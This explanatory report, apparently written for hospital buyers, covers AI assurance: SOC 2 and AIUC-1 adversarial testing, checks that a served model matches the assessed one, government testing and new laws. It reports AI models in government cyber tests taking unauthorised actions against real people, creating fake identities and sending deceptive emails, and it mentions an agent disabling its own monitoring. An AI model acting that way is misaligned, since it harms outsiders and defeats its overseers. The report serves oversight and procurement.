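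In the process Sensiba (2026) describes, an accredited audit firm reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs. AIUC then attacks the agent with thousands of adversarial prompts, which Schellman describes as scenarios drawn from real incidents, and decides whether to issue a certificate. For a hospital's drug-information agent, the audit firm might confirm that a filter is switched on, and AIUC might try to make the agent reveal another patient's record. AIUC repeats the behavioural tests every quarter, though the developer can change the model between tests. An agent that passes in January and fails in April would lose its clean record within months, whereas an ISO auditor might not return until the following year.

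AIUC has more roles than any single body under ISO/IEC 42001. It publishes its own standard, accredits the audit firms, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and provides insurance. Sensiba earned full accreditation after AIUC watched it audit Cresta, which makes AI for customer service. This is a sensible way to check an auditor's competence, and a young standard may need one organisation to coordinate these roles. But if AIUC's tests are too easy, there is no separate accreditation body that could detect this. A hospital that relies on the certificate should ask for the test results, including how many attacks succeeded before the developer made repairs.

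In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering. It pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and its quarterly retests (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). The partners claim it is the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*), though both have an interest in selling it. The combination makes sense because an accountant can establish that a company controls access to its systems, and AIUC's testers can establish that an agent resists certain attacks. However, "business risk" leaves out most of the harm to the public that frontier safety frameworks address.

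### One broken promise and three accurate documents

Suppose a developer holds all three documents. Its published framework promises to withhold any model that scores 50% or more on its biological weapons test. In April, it breaks that promise by releasing a model that scored 55%, with a filter to block dangerous requests, and tells nobody about the score. The table covers the lines that a hospital would find in the documents, all of which are accurate.

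| Line in the document | What it tells the hospital | Why the April release need not appear |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, system: the business API | Which service the accountant examined | The biological tests took place in the research division, outside the described system |
| SOC 2, criteria: security and confidentiality | The controls concern unauthorised access and confidential data | Neither subject requires a judgement on whether a model is too dangerous to sell |
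| SOC 2, test: a manager approved each sampled change, with no exceptions | Somebody signed off the releases in the sample | The control doesn't require the manager to look at the biological score |
| SOC 2, opinion: unqualified | The company met its relevant service commitments, such as encrypting customers' data | The safety framework isn't among those commitments |
| ISO/IEC 42001, scope: developing and providing AI models | The management system includes the people who decide on releases | The auditors sampled other releases |
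| ISO/IEC 42001, result: conforms | The company has a working process for assessing and treating AI risks | The standard sets no biological threshold |
| AIUC-1, subject: a customer support agent | One agent passed | The agent may run on a different model |
| AIUC-1, tests: passed | The agent resisted the attacks that AIUC tried | The filter may have blocked every dangerous request, but the promise was to withhold the model |

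The ISO auditors had the best chance of finding the breach. If they had picked the April release and compared it with the framework, they could have reported that the company ignored its own procedure. But the company could have avoided even this by raising the threshold to 60% in March through a properly documented decision, which would have weakened its promise while keeping its management system well run.

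AIUC's testers might also ask an agent for help with a weapon, since societal impact is one of the standard's six principles. A refusal would be a good sign about the agent, but it would not show what the underlying model can do without its filter, which is what the developer's threshold is based on.

A developer could include the promise in one of these examinations. For example, it could add a control to its SOC 2 description that bars anyone from releasing a model without a recorded score below the threshold, and the accountant could test that control. Customers could also ask for an agreed-upon procedures report, the alternative that Sensiba sells for AI, in which an accountant carries out specified steps and reports the findings without giving an overall opinion. The accountant could list every model released between January and June, find each one's biological score, and report any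 score of 50% or more. These steps would reveal the April release if the list was complete and the recorded scores were genuine. The report would cost far less than a full audit, but it would not assess whether 50% was a sensible threshold.

### How to read a report

The first thing to look for in a SOC 2 report is an opinion signed by a firm of certified public accountants, because a document without one isn't a SOC 2 report. In *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, the audit firm Linford & Co describes reading a vendor's supposed SOC 2 report with a client. The document had a description of the system, a list of controls and a statement by management that the controls met the criteria, but it had no accountant's opinion because the vendor had put it together by itself.

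The hospital should then compare the company named in the report with the one named in its contract. Large developers sell through subsidiaries, and a report on the American parent may leave out a European subsidiary with its own staff and systems. The hospital should also check that the report covers the product it is buying. If it buys the model through a cloud provider, that provider may run the service, and the developer's report on its own API may barely apply.

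It is easy to overlook the dates a report covers. A Type 2 report for January to June contains no tests from October, when the hospital signs. Companies often cover the months since the report with a letter from their managers stating that nothing important has changed. The accountant has not checked this letter, so the hospital must rely on the developer's word for those months.

A report can exclude the part of the service that matters most. A developer may rent its servers from another company and "carve out" that company's controls, so that the accountant doesn't test them. The practice is common enough that the AICPA provides a template for such reports, *Illustrative Management Assertion and Service Auditor's Report for a Type 2 Examination*. The hospital would then also need the server company's own SOC 2 report.

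That template also provides for "complementary user entity controls", the tasks the customer must do for the developer's controls to work. A report might list removing former employees from the hospital's list of users and protecting its passwords among these tasks. If a nurse leaves and the hospital forgets to close the account, the nurse can go on reading patient records even though the developer's login system works as the report describes. Someone at the hospital has to be responsible for each task, but procurement staff may never pass the list on to the IT department.

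Buyers have to judge how serious an exception is. Two late removals out of 25 may be tolerable, particularly if management explains what it changed afterwards. That explanation usually appears in the report, but the accountant's opinion may not cover it. The same exception two years running would be a worse sign than several minor ones in a company's first report.

Desai, who runs Schellman, adds that buyers should ask who performed an assessment, whether the assessors had the right expertise, and whether the same firm helped design the controls. She is commenting on the White House Accord, which calls for outside assessors without defining who qualifies or what independence requires. Her firm would gain from stricter accreditation rules, but a hospital can ask these questions whether or not it hires a firm like hers.

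### The allegations against Delve

Even a careful reader of a report can be misled if the auditor didn't do the work. In March 2026, an anonymous writer using the name DeepDelver accused Delve, a company that sells software for preparing SOC 2 and other compliance reports, of producing false evidence, writing auditors' conclusions for them and sending clients to firms that approved reports without proper examination (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*).

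IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises allegations that audit conclusions existed before the observation periods had ended, and that reports described controls as effective although evidence was missing for access reviews, logging or incident response tests. If the allegations are accurate, IANS Research writes, hundreds of companies may be relying on attestations that don't reflect real controls or testing.

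Delve denies this. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says the company doesn't conduct audits or issue SOC 2 reports, and that its platform collects information and helps customers implement compliance requirements. According to IANS Research, Delve also told critics that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates.

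These remain allegations from an anonymous source. Delve is right that templates are normal in this business. A template for a security policy is harmless if the company follows the policy, but a prewritten test result would not be. The auditor's working papers should show whether results were prewritten, but customers don't see those papers.

The claim about timing matters most for a buyer, because testing over a period makes a Type 2 report more useful than a Type 1. If an auditor passed every company before that period ended, the hospital could not tell from a pass whether the controls worked.

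Delve's defence also highlights an awkward arrangement in which the company being examined pays for the software that gathers the evidence, and the auditor may receive most of the evidence through that software. This can save time without weakening the audit if the auditor takes some records directly from the original systems. A hospital can ask whether the auditor did so, and can look up the audit firm's licence and latest peer review, in which other accountants inspect the firm's work. The AICPA has given peer reviewers guidance on SOC 2 risks, according to a headline in Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026).

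### What buyers gain

Despite these gaps, a genuine Type 2 report addresses some of the hospital's everyday concerns better than a frontier safety framework does. The hospital wants to know that strangers can't read its patients' records and that former employees of the developer can't log in. An accountant who has tested the access controls for a year can give a firmer answer than the developer's sales team. If the described system includes the model weights, the report may also contain some information about their security, the subject on which companies disclosed least in the White House study.

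The checks can also be repeated. A developer that expects the accountant back next year has a reason to keep removing old accounts, and the hospital can compare successive reports to see whether an exception still appears. AIUC-1's quarterly tests offer the same benefits more often.

Standard documents make suppliers easier to compare. A-LIGN's *A Guide to SOC 2 Reporting* describes the basic structure that SOC 2 reports share, so a reader who has learned where to find the exceptions in one report can find them in the next. The comparison works only if the reports have similar scopes, because a developer with three exceptions across its whole service may be safer than a developer with no exceptions in a report that covers a small part of its service.

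A shared report could save customers and developers a lot of work. Suppose 300 customers would each spend 30 hours questioning a developer about its security, for a total of 9,000 hours. If a shared report cuts that to five hours each, the total falls to 1,500. The developer also answers the same questions once instead of 300 times, and a small clinic that could never afford its own auditor can read the same report as a large hospital.

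Demand for standard reports on AI vendors seems to be growing. In a survey of 261 people at financial firms, ACA Group's *86% of Financial Services Firms Use AI* (2026) found that 55% of firms had tightened their checks on AI vendors, up from 43% a year earlier. The respondents were clients of ACA, a compliance consultancy, or members of a compliance society, so they may be more careful than most. Their firms could save the most time by using standard reports for routine questions about passwords, backups and access, and use that time to check the promises those reports leave out.

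## Showing that the delivered model is the one assessed

Every document a hospital might collect, from a SOC 2 report to a review by METR, describes a system as it was when someone examined it. With a hosted service, though, a nurse's question goes to whatever system the provider is running at that moment, which may have changed since the examination.

The model's name doesn't show whether the two are the same. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that a name only routes a request to a service. Behind it are model weights, system instructions, filters, settings and hardware, and the provider can change any of them without changing the name. The service can move away from the assessed version in several ways:

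- **A new version.** In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable with its users. OpenAI reversed the update within four days, and the model had the same name throughout.
- **Compression.** A provider can store the weights less precisely, known as quantisation, to save memory and money.
- **Changed instructions.** Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, count three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the instructions given to Grok on X.
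- **A safeguard switched off.** An engineer might disable a filter that blocks legitimate drug questions and forget to turn it back on.
- **A different host.** A cloud company or reseller may run an altered copy, or another model altogether.

The provider may not know that anything has changed. Chauvin and colleagues also cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that went unnoticed for weeks in 2025, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

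Some providers offer dated model versions that are meant to stay fixed. To see whether they do, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 responses from six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026. Four of the names were dated versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, and two were undated.

They repeatedly sent the same prompt from the same account with the same settings, and recorded the code that OpenAI attached to each response to identify the configuration behind it. They received between 37 and 223 different codes for each model name, and no code accounted for more than 19% of a name's responses. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the code covers, so a new code may reflect a different server rather than a different model. Either way, the hospital can't use the code to confirm that it is still getting the assessed configuration.

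### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. An assessor could calculate the hash of the weights it tested and include the hash in its report. The developer could also digitally sign the file with a private key that only it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the file and whether it has changed since.

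A hospital that runs an openly published model on its own servers has the weights file, so it can calculate the file's hash and compare it with the one in the assessor's report. A match proves that the weights are the same, but not that the filters or system instructions are, unless the assessor hashed those too. A compressed copy will fail the check even if it behaves almost identically.

If the developer keeps its weights secret, the hospital has no file to hash. The developer could send a signed receipt with every answer, naming the model that produced it. But as *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out, such a receipt is "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect".

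### Attestation by secure hardware

Some server chips can produce better evidence. They contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area that encrypts a program's memory so that the machine's operator can't read or alter it with ordinary software. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what is running inside:

1. The chip calculates a hash of the software as it loads.
2. It signs the hash with a key that nobody can extract from it. If a graphics processor (GPU) runs the model, the GPU supplies its own signed report. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), NVIDIA's report lets the customer verify that the GPU is genuine and in its protected mode, which still leaves open what model it is running.
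3. The software calculates the hash of the weights and adds it to the signed evidence. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes this step for secret weights on an open-source server. Outsiders can trust the hash because they can read the code that calculated it.
4. The hospital checks the signatures and compares the hashes with those in the assessor's report.

To check the evidence, the hospital needs the chip maker's public keys and the expected hashes, but not the weights. If everything matches, the hospital knows that a protected machine loaded the assessed model. It also needs to know that the answers it receives come from that machine, because a provider could show evidence from one machine and answer from another. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore propose that the protected machine sign each answer with a key tied to the evidence. The check does not cover a filter that runs elsewhere.

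*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses such hardware to link an audit to the service customers later use. The assessor sends encrypted test questions and code to the protected machine, and the developer sends encrypted weights, so neither has to reveal its secrets to the other. The machine runs the test and publishes a signed record of the score with hashes of the model and the test. When a customer asks a question, a protected machine loads the model and stops if its hash does not match the record. Otherwise, it returns an answer with evidence linking it to the audited score.

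The researchers tried this on Amazon's servers with a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It worked, but it was slow and expensive. The protected machine produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. The cost per 100,000 tokens was $5.80 against $0.12, or about 48 times as much. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times leaves out the cost of the protection itself.)

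The compressed model also answered 51.4% of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full model. This difference matters because the protocol lets a developer have a compressed model audited and then serve the full version. The evidence proves that the compressed model was derived from the full one, but not that the two behave alike.

Most of the slowdown came from running the model without a GPU. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran a similar model on a protected GPU. With 64 simultaneous requests, it produced 943 tokens a second, less than 3% slower than the 971 it produced without protection. If larger models do as well, speed is not a good reason for a provider to refuse. But the provider still has to build the system and let outsiders inspect the software that serves the model.

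Researchers disagree about how well the hardware would resist the provider itself. Schnabl and colleagues argue that encrypted memory keeps out even attackers with physical access, but they also cite several published attacks on such chips. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes these environments as designed to withstand software attacks. Because the provider or its cloud host has physical access to the machines, the hospital shouldn't count on attestation to expose determined cheating. Attestation is much stronger evidence against carelessness and quiet cost-cutting, since faking it would take a deliberate and skilled attack.

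A provider could avoid relying on the chip maker by supplying a mathematical proof that it ran a particular model. These proofs are still too slow for routine use. *FlashProve-Next* cites an earlier system, the most efficient its authors knew of, which took roughly 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as a normal service takes to process the prompt.

### Comparing answers

Without the provider's help, a customer can only study the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, put the same prompts to a service and to a reference copy of the model, and measured how far apart the two sets of answers were:

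Distance = M(reference, reference) + M(service, service) − 2 × M(reference, service)

M is the average number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If both sets of answers come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. With about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test typically caught 77% of altered models when set to wrongly flag an honest service 5% of the time. The test found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 differed from the weights Meta had published. It could not show whether the cause was compression, a fault or a different model.

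Cai and colleagues then considered a provider that tries to avoid getting caught by sending only 20% of requests to a compressed model. The same test flagged this provider about 5% of the time, no more often than it flagged an honest one. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing did no better than guessing at telling full models from compressed ones. Benchmark scores hardly changed either. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

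Compression that hardly changes a model's average score can still change how it responds in rare cases, such as to a skilled attacker. A safety assessment is about those cases, so compression can matter to it even when a hospital might reasonably not care because the answers it gets hardly change.

A newer test does better against partial substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. After adjusting for settings that honest providers vary, such as the randomness of answers, it counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected. When a provider substituted another model for 10% of requests, the test detected this with 200 requests in at least 69% of trials, in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. On 26 honest services, it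 raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of trials. In one combination, however, it never detected an older release of the same model substituted at the 10% rate.

The *API-TAIL* test needs the claimed model's weights, so a customer can't use it on a closed model. For closed models sold through resellers, the official service can be the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 model endpoints at three unofficial resellers, using a fingerprinting tool that sends chosen questions and matches the answers to known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 failed. In a trial where the researchers knew which model was running, the tool missed 5% of substitutions, while Gao and colleagues' test missed 19%.

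A service can perform poorly even when a fingerprint correctly identifies its model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through the official service but only about 37% through the resellers, although the tool identified the model correctly at all three. Zhang and colleagues' results don't establish the cause. A hospital should therefore test any service on its own drug questions, even if the service passes the identity check. Comparing a service with the official one also can't show whether the developer has changed the official service since an assessor examined it.

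The hospital can look for changes in the model over time. Chauvin and colleagues search for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two possible first tokens, because even a slight change to the model tends to shift that split. They record 50 answers to each prompt as a baseline, then later send five prompts three times each. Over 23 days, they found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. In one case, the host Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model, a change it had announced in its public changelog. At the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year.

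This method shows that something changed, but *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) notes that it doesn't establish which model the baseline came from. An assessor could solve this by recording the baseline during the assessment and giving it to customers. A provider that recognised the prompts could still answer them with the assessed model, so Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some prompts secret and replacing them regularly.

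### Promises that no model check can reach

Even with perfect proof that the assessed model answered every question, the hospital wouldn't know whether the developer kept enough security staff, reported its incidents or has a dangerous model it hasn't released. Attestation also doesn't show that the developer kept its promises about the model it delivered. The developer in the earlier example, which released a model that scored 55% after promising to withhold it, could still provide flawless attestation for that model. Attestation can show that one model ran on one machine, but it can't rule out that other models ran elsewhere. To do that, an assessor would have to account for the developer's computing power, as the highest assurance levels require.

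### What to put in the contract

Most customers will have to rely partly on contract terms. Ristea and Mavroudis observe that auditors who can't tell whether a system has changed must either reassess it on a fixed schedule or treat every use as possibly involving an uncertified system. AIUC-1's quarterly retests follow such a schedule. A contract can instead require the developer to keep the assessed configuration, give notice before changing it, and arrange a new assessment if the change is important.

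A contract that fixes the model version (version pinning) should specify more than a dated name. It should list the weights (by hash, if the developer will provide one), their numerical precision, the system instructions, the filters and their settings, and the host. A pinned version may lack recent security fixes, so the developer needs freedom to make urgent repairs.

| Change | Notice to the hospital | What triggers or limits reassessment |
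|---|---|---|
| New or retrained weights | 30 days before | Assessor repeats the model and safeguard tests before the hospital switches |
| Compression | 30 days before | Assessor repeats a sample of safety tests; hospital reruns its drug questions |
| Filter loosened or removed | 30 days before | Assessor attacks the new filter |
| Filter tightened in an emergency | Within 24 hours after | Hospital checks that legitimate questions still get through |
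| New host | 30 days before | Hospital obtains new attestation or compares answers with the old service |
| Unexplained alarm from monitoring | Developer explains within five days | Assessor investigates if the explanation is inadequate |

Small changes can add up without any one of them triggering a reassessment, so the contract should also set a latest date for the next reassessment. The hospital still depends on the developer to report changes honestly, but its own monitoring may reveal when the developer doesn't. A small clinic probably can't negotiate these terms, but it can at least prefer a provider that publishes a changelog and rerun its own test questions whenever a new entry appears.

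## Government testing and audits required by law

A small clinic can't negotiate change notices with a frontier developer, and even a large hospital won't get to test an unreleased model. Governments can do both more easily. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain's technology department both test frontier models before release. Legislatures can also require developers to accept an examination and fine them if they refuse, although most government testing is still voluntary.

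### What the government testers do

Developers give CAISI and AISI early access to their models under voluntary agreements, usually shortly before a release. The testers focus on severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and try to bypass the developer's safeguards.

Government testers can draw on resources that private assessors lack. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law, lists classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing among them. For example, someone who knows where most amateurs fail when making a pathogen can tell whether a model's answer would get them past that step. But Khan (2026), in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that the US government can't yet use these resources easily. Officials would need security clearances and data-sharing arrangements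 that don't exist in usable form, and the government also lacks the developers' testing methods and staff.

The testers publish some findings, and developers often summarise others in their safety reports, but customers seldom see the full results. AISI has said since 2024 that its tests are not comprehensive and that it doesn't aim to declare any system safe. A salesperson who tells a hospital that a model "passed" government testing is therefore claiming more than the testers do.

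AISI's tests can show buyers how a model behaves. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, tried to manipulate the people who maintain software there, and sent deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safety filters. Its researchers still don't fully understand why the models turned to real targets.

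A hospital that wants an AI agent to read its email and update patient records should take this episode as a reason to limit what the agent can access. The hospital can't treat the 19 actions as a failure rate, because AISI said they came from a few connected behaviours, and the product on sale has filters that the tested models lacked. The episode also shows that testing can harm outsiders. AISI is now building new network controls and real-time monitoring for its tests.

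### The unpublished US review framework

In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to write a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. They finished it by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor, and presented it to leading AI companies a few days later. The companies at the meeting agreed to the framework, which the administration does not plan to publish.

Public information about the framework comes from the order and from people familiar with the briefing. According to Nolan, a developer can submit a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close to launch-ready as possible. Officials from several parts of government review the model. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, but one person familiar with the briefing said that it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art"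 or "national-security risk". Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, and officials can classify the process for making that decision. The framework appears not to cover openly published models.

Testing a launch-ready model is useful because it resembles the one customers will receive more closely than an early version would. Submitted models would also be kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and the company's own employees would have limited access, which could reduce the risk from internal use during the review. But a company that learns of a serious fault two weeks before a planned launch has little time to fix it and a strong commercial reason to launch anyway.

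When a developer tells a hospital that the government has reviewed its model, the hospital still doesn't know what officials tested, what result would have worried them, or whether the developer changed anything afterwards. If developers release every reviewed model whatever officials find, the statement is equally true of good and bad models, so a hospital that thought there was a 60% chance that the developer was keeping its safety commitments should still put the chance at 60%.

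The hospital might learn something about the developer's compliance from its decision to volunteer. If 90% of compliant developers submit their models and only 60% of non-compliant ones do, the estimate rises to 69%. But if nearly all the large developers take part, as the August meeting suggests they might, participation hardly helps the hospital distinguish compliant developers from non-compliant ones. If a model hasn't been reviewed, the developer may have refused or the model may not qualify, and the hospital can't tell which without the definitions.

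Officials have good reasons to keep some of this secret. Developers could train their models to do well on published questions, and the questions might help somebody plan an attack. Medical schools face a milder version of this problem, so they publish the syllabus but not the exam questions. The government could likewise publish the subjects it tests, the kinds of result that count as serious, and what happens after one. Withholding this information from the public does little to prevent gaming when the companies being tested have attended a briefing on the framework.

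In September, twenty-eight organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, wrote to Trump asking the government to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They accepted that the government may have to withhold some portions for national security, but warned that sharing this information only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models.

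Nolan reports that smaller developers have the same worry, because customers may come to prefer "government-approved" models. A hospital that excluded every unreviewed model would add to this pressure, and might reject a safer open model that the government never offered to examine.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes a four-point plan. The companies promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and staff with enough authority to keep the models from hacking into other systems. The plan also calls for outside assessment and an independent board-level committee to review internal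 reports on the controls' progress.

These promises and their order are sensible. If an agent disabled its own monitoring, for example, the controls ought to detect it, the outside assessor could check whether they had, and the committee would hear about it from someone other than the manager responsible. But the requirements for outside assessment are broad, and as Desai of Schellman complained, the Accord doesn't specify who is qualified to do it. A company could claim to have honoured the Accord whether it brought in a large team for a year or hired a consultant for a week.

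The White House announced no way to enforce the commitments. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said it was a start and wouldn't be the only thing the companies ever did. A signatory that never hired an assessor would break its word to the president but wouldn't violate any law created by the Accord. It would face more legal risk if it falsely told customers that it had hired one, because states can sue companies for misleading the public.

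The hospital can get more out of the Accord than the White House can if the developer wants the hospital's business. It can ask who the assessor is, what the assessment covered and when the board committee last met, then write the answers into the contract. If a signatory won't answer, the hospital has reason to doubt the rest of its claims.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own framework mostly risked embarrassment, but California's attorney general can now seek up to $1m for each violation.

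Within weeks, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the company had failed to follow its safety commitments, which California law had made legally binding (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed this, saying that it was complying with the law and that a passage in its safety report on the model was meant to clarify ambiguous language in the framework.

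Even when the law requires a developer to follow its own safety framework, the developer has an advantage in explaining what an ambiguous sentence meant, because it wrote the framework. The law also lets a developer change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge in February 2026 would have been lawful under those terms.

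SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors and to disclose how far they were involved with a new model. It doesn't require an independent audit, so a developer that barely uses assessors can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act is similar, and allows penalties of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

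The European Union relies on a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives companies that sign it a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, as well as their own staff. They can skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked for qualified evaluators early enough and couldn't find any. Results go to the EU's AI Office, and the public may get a summary. Fines apply to breaches of the Act itself and can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

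| Rule | Outside checks | Start | What a hospital should ask the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None required; developer discloses how it uses outside assessors | January 2026 | Which assessors examined this model, and what did they see? |
| New York RAISE Act | None required | January 2027 | Has the framework changed since we signed? |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent audit every year | 2028 | Can we read the auditor's conclusions and exclusions? |
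| EU code of practice | Independent evaluation of models with systemic risk, with exceptions | Signed from August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | Did you use an exception for this model, and why? |

A two-year agreement that a hospital signs in January 2027 could end before the first Illinois audit report exists. Even then, an audit of whether a developer follows its own framework could find full compliance with a framework that is inadequate.

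Two California measures concern the assessors themselves. AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors, and SB 813 provides for independent verifiers. A registry would help a hospital, for example, identify an auditor and confirm that it exists. It wouldn't show that the auditor is competent unless the state also tested auditors before listing them or removed those who did poor work.

### Licensed verifiers

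Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which the government decides what outcomes count as safe and licenses private expert bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check whether AI systems achieve them. Participation is voluntary, and companies that take part earn a label that customers can trust and more certainty about their legal position. Fathom has spent two years developing and promoting this model.

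For example, a state might decide that a drug-information agent must not reveal one patient's records to another, and set a maximum failure rate. A licensed organisation would then attack the agent with its own tools and measure how often it fails. A hospital would know what the label means before asking for the report, which it wouldn't if the certificate were based on the developer's own targets.

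Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot of licensed verifiers in May 2026, a month after Virginia ordered a study of the model. Neither has yet produced evidence that licensed verifiers catch more faults than other assessors. Edelman's study of website seals suggests tracking which developers volunteer for the pilot.

The legal certainty could also hurt the hospital. Suppose a state gave developers with the label a defence against negligence claims. The hospital would know more about the agent when buying it, but if the agent later leaked records, a court might reject a claim that would otherwise have succeeded. A buyer of a verified product therefore has reason to ask a lawyer whether the verification limits what it can claim.

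### Three federal proposals

In June 2026, three proposals for a national law appeared within about ten days. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan. All three would have outsiders examine frontier models, but they differ on who sets the standard, who picks the outsider, and what happens when a model does badly. The table draws on OpenAI's blueprint and on the comparisons by Fathom and Khan.

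| | Great American AI Act draft | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | CAISI sets safety outcomes | CAISI sets safety outcomes | CAISI sets methods for technical assessments; the yearly audit covers legal duties and the developer's own framework |
| Who checks | Organisations licensed by CAISI | Qualified independent evaluators | CAISI before release, a yearly auditor, and assessors certified by CAISI |
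| Who picks the checker | Choice limited to licensed organisations | Rules against shopping for a lenient evaluator | The developer hires its yearly auditor |
| Who can stop a release | A court, if an attorney general asks | The government | Nobody outside the company |

Fathom calls OpenAI's separation of developer and tester the weakest of the three because the developer hires its own auditor. That criticism is fair for the yearly audit, but it leaves out the other half of OpenAI's plan, which is periodic technical assessments by organisations certified by CAISI. These would cover model security, internal monitoring, powerful systems used only inside the company, and progress toward AI that improves itself. The findings would go to CAISI, so customers might learn little from them directly, but the assessments would examine parts of the company that a test of the public product would miss.

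OpenAI would also make a CAISI evaluation compulsory before the most capable models go on sale. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

That last rule could let companies launch models before CAISI finishes evaluating them. Suppose the deadline is 30 days, each evaluation takes 20, and CAISI has enough staff for two at a time. If three companies submit models on the same day, the third evaluation starts on day 20 and finishes on day 40, but the third company can legally launch on day 30, with its evaluation half done. Khan argues that the requirement would only be as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every frontier release. OpenAI wants the deadline so that delay doesn't discourage gradual release,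 in which a company learns from each version. That concern is reasonable, but a rule could also extend the deadline when CAISI has found something serious and needs more time.

Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests. This would protect people who have no contract with the developer and aren't protected by a hospital's own caution. It would also make the tester's mistakes more harmful. If a faulty test flagged a model that answers drug questions more accurately than the old one, every hospital would have to wait for it, including those that had carefully checked the model themselves. The draft act's court process lets the developer contest the finding first, but a court may take too long when a release is dangerous.

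Khan also questions whether a market of private assessors is necessary when there are only about five frontier developers. A government team could be faster and more independent. Private assessors would still be useful for the many companies that build products on those developers' models, including most firms that sell software to hospitals.

OpenAI wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, which would give developers one set of rules. Khan warns that Congress can cancel state rules in a day, while CAISI would need years to develop tests for risks such as loss of control, which nobody yet knows how to measure well. Developers might therefore be free of SB 53's duty to follow their frameworks before the federal replacement works.

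In its blueprint, OpenAI proposes that federal agencies stop using frontier systems that haven't had a recognised safety evaluation, and that the evaluation cover the system as deployed, including its safeguards. This would directly affect hospitals run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, which could insist on an evaluation simply by following the rules. Private hospitals could adopt the same requirement, and developers that had already met it for the government would have little reason to object.

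Congress had not agreed on any of this by the autumn. By then Trahan was also co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, which would give oversight to a civilian agency. Duball reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

### California's suit against OpenAI

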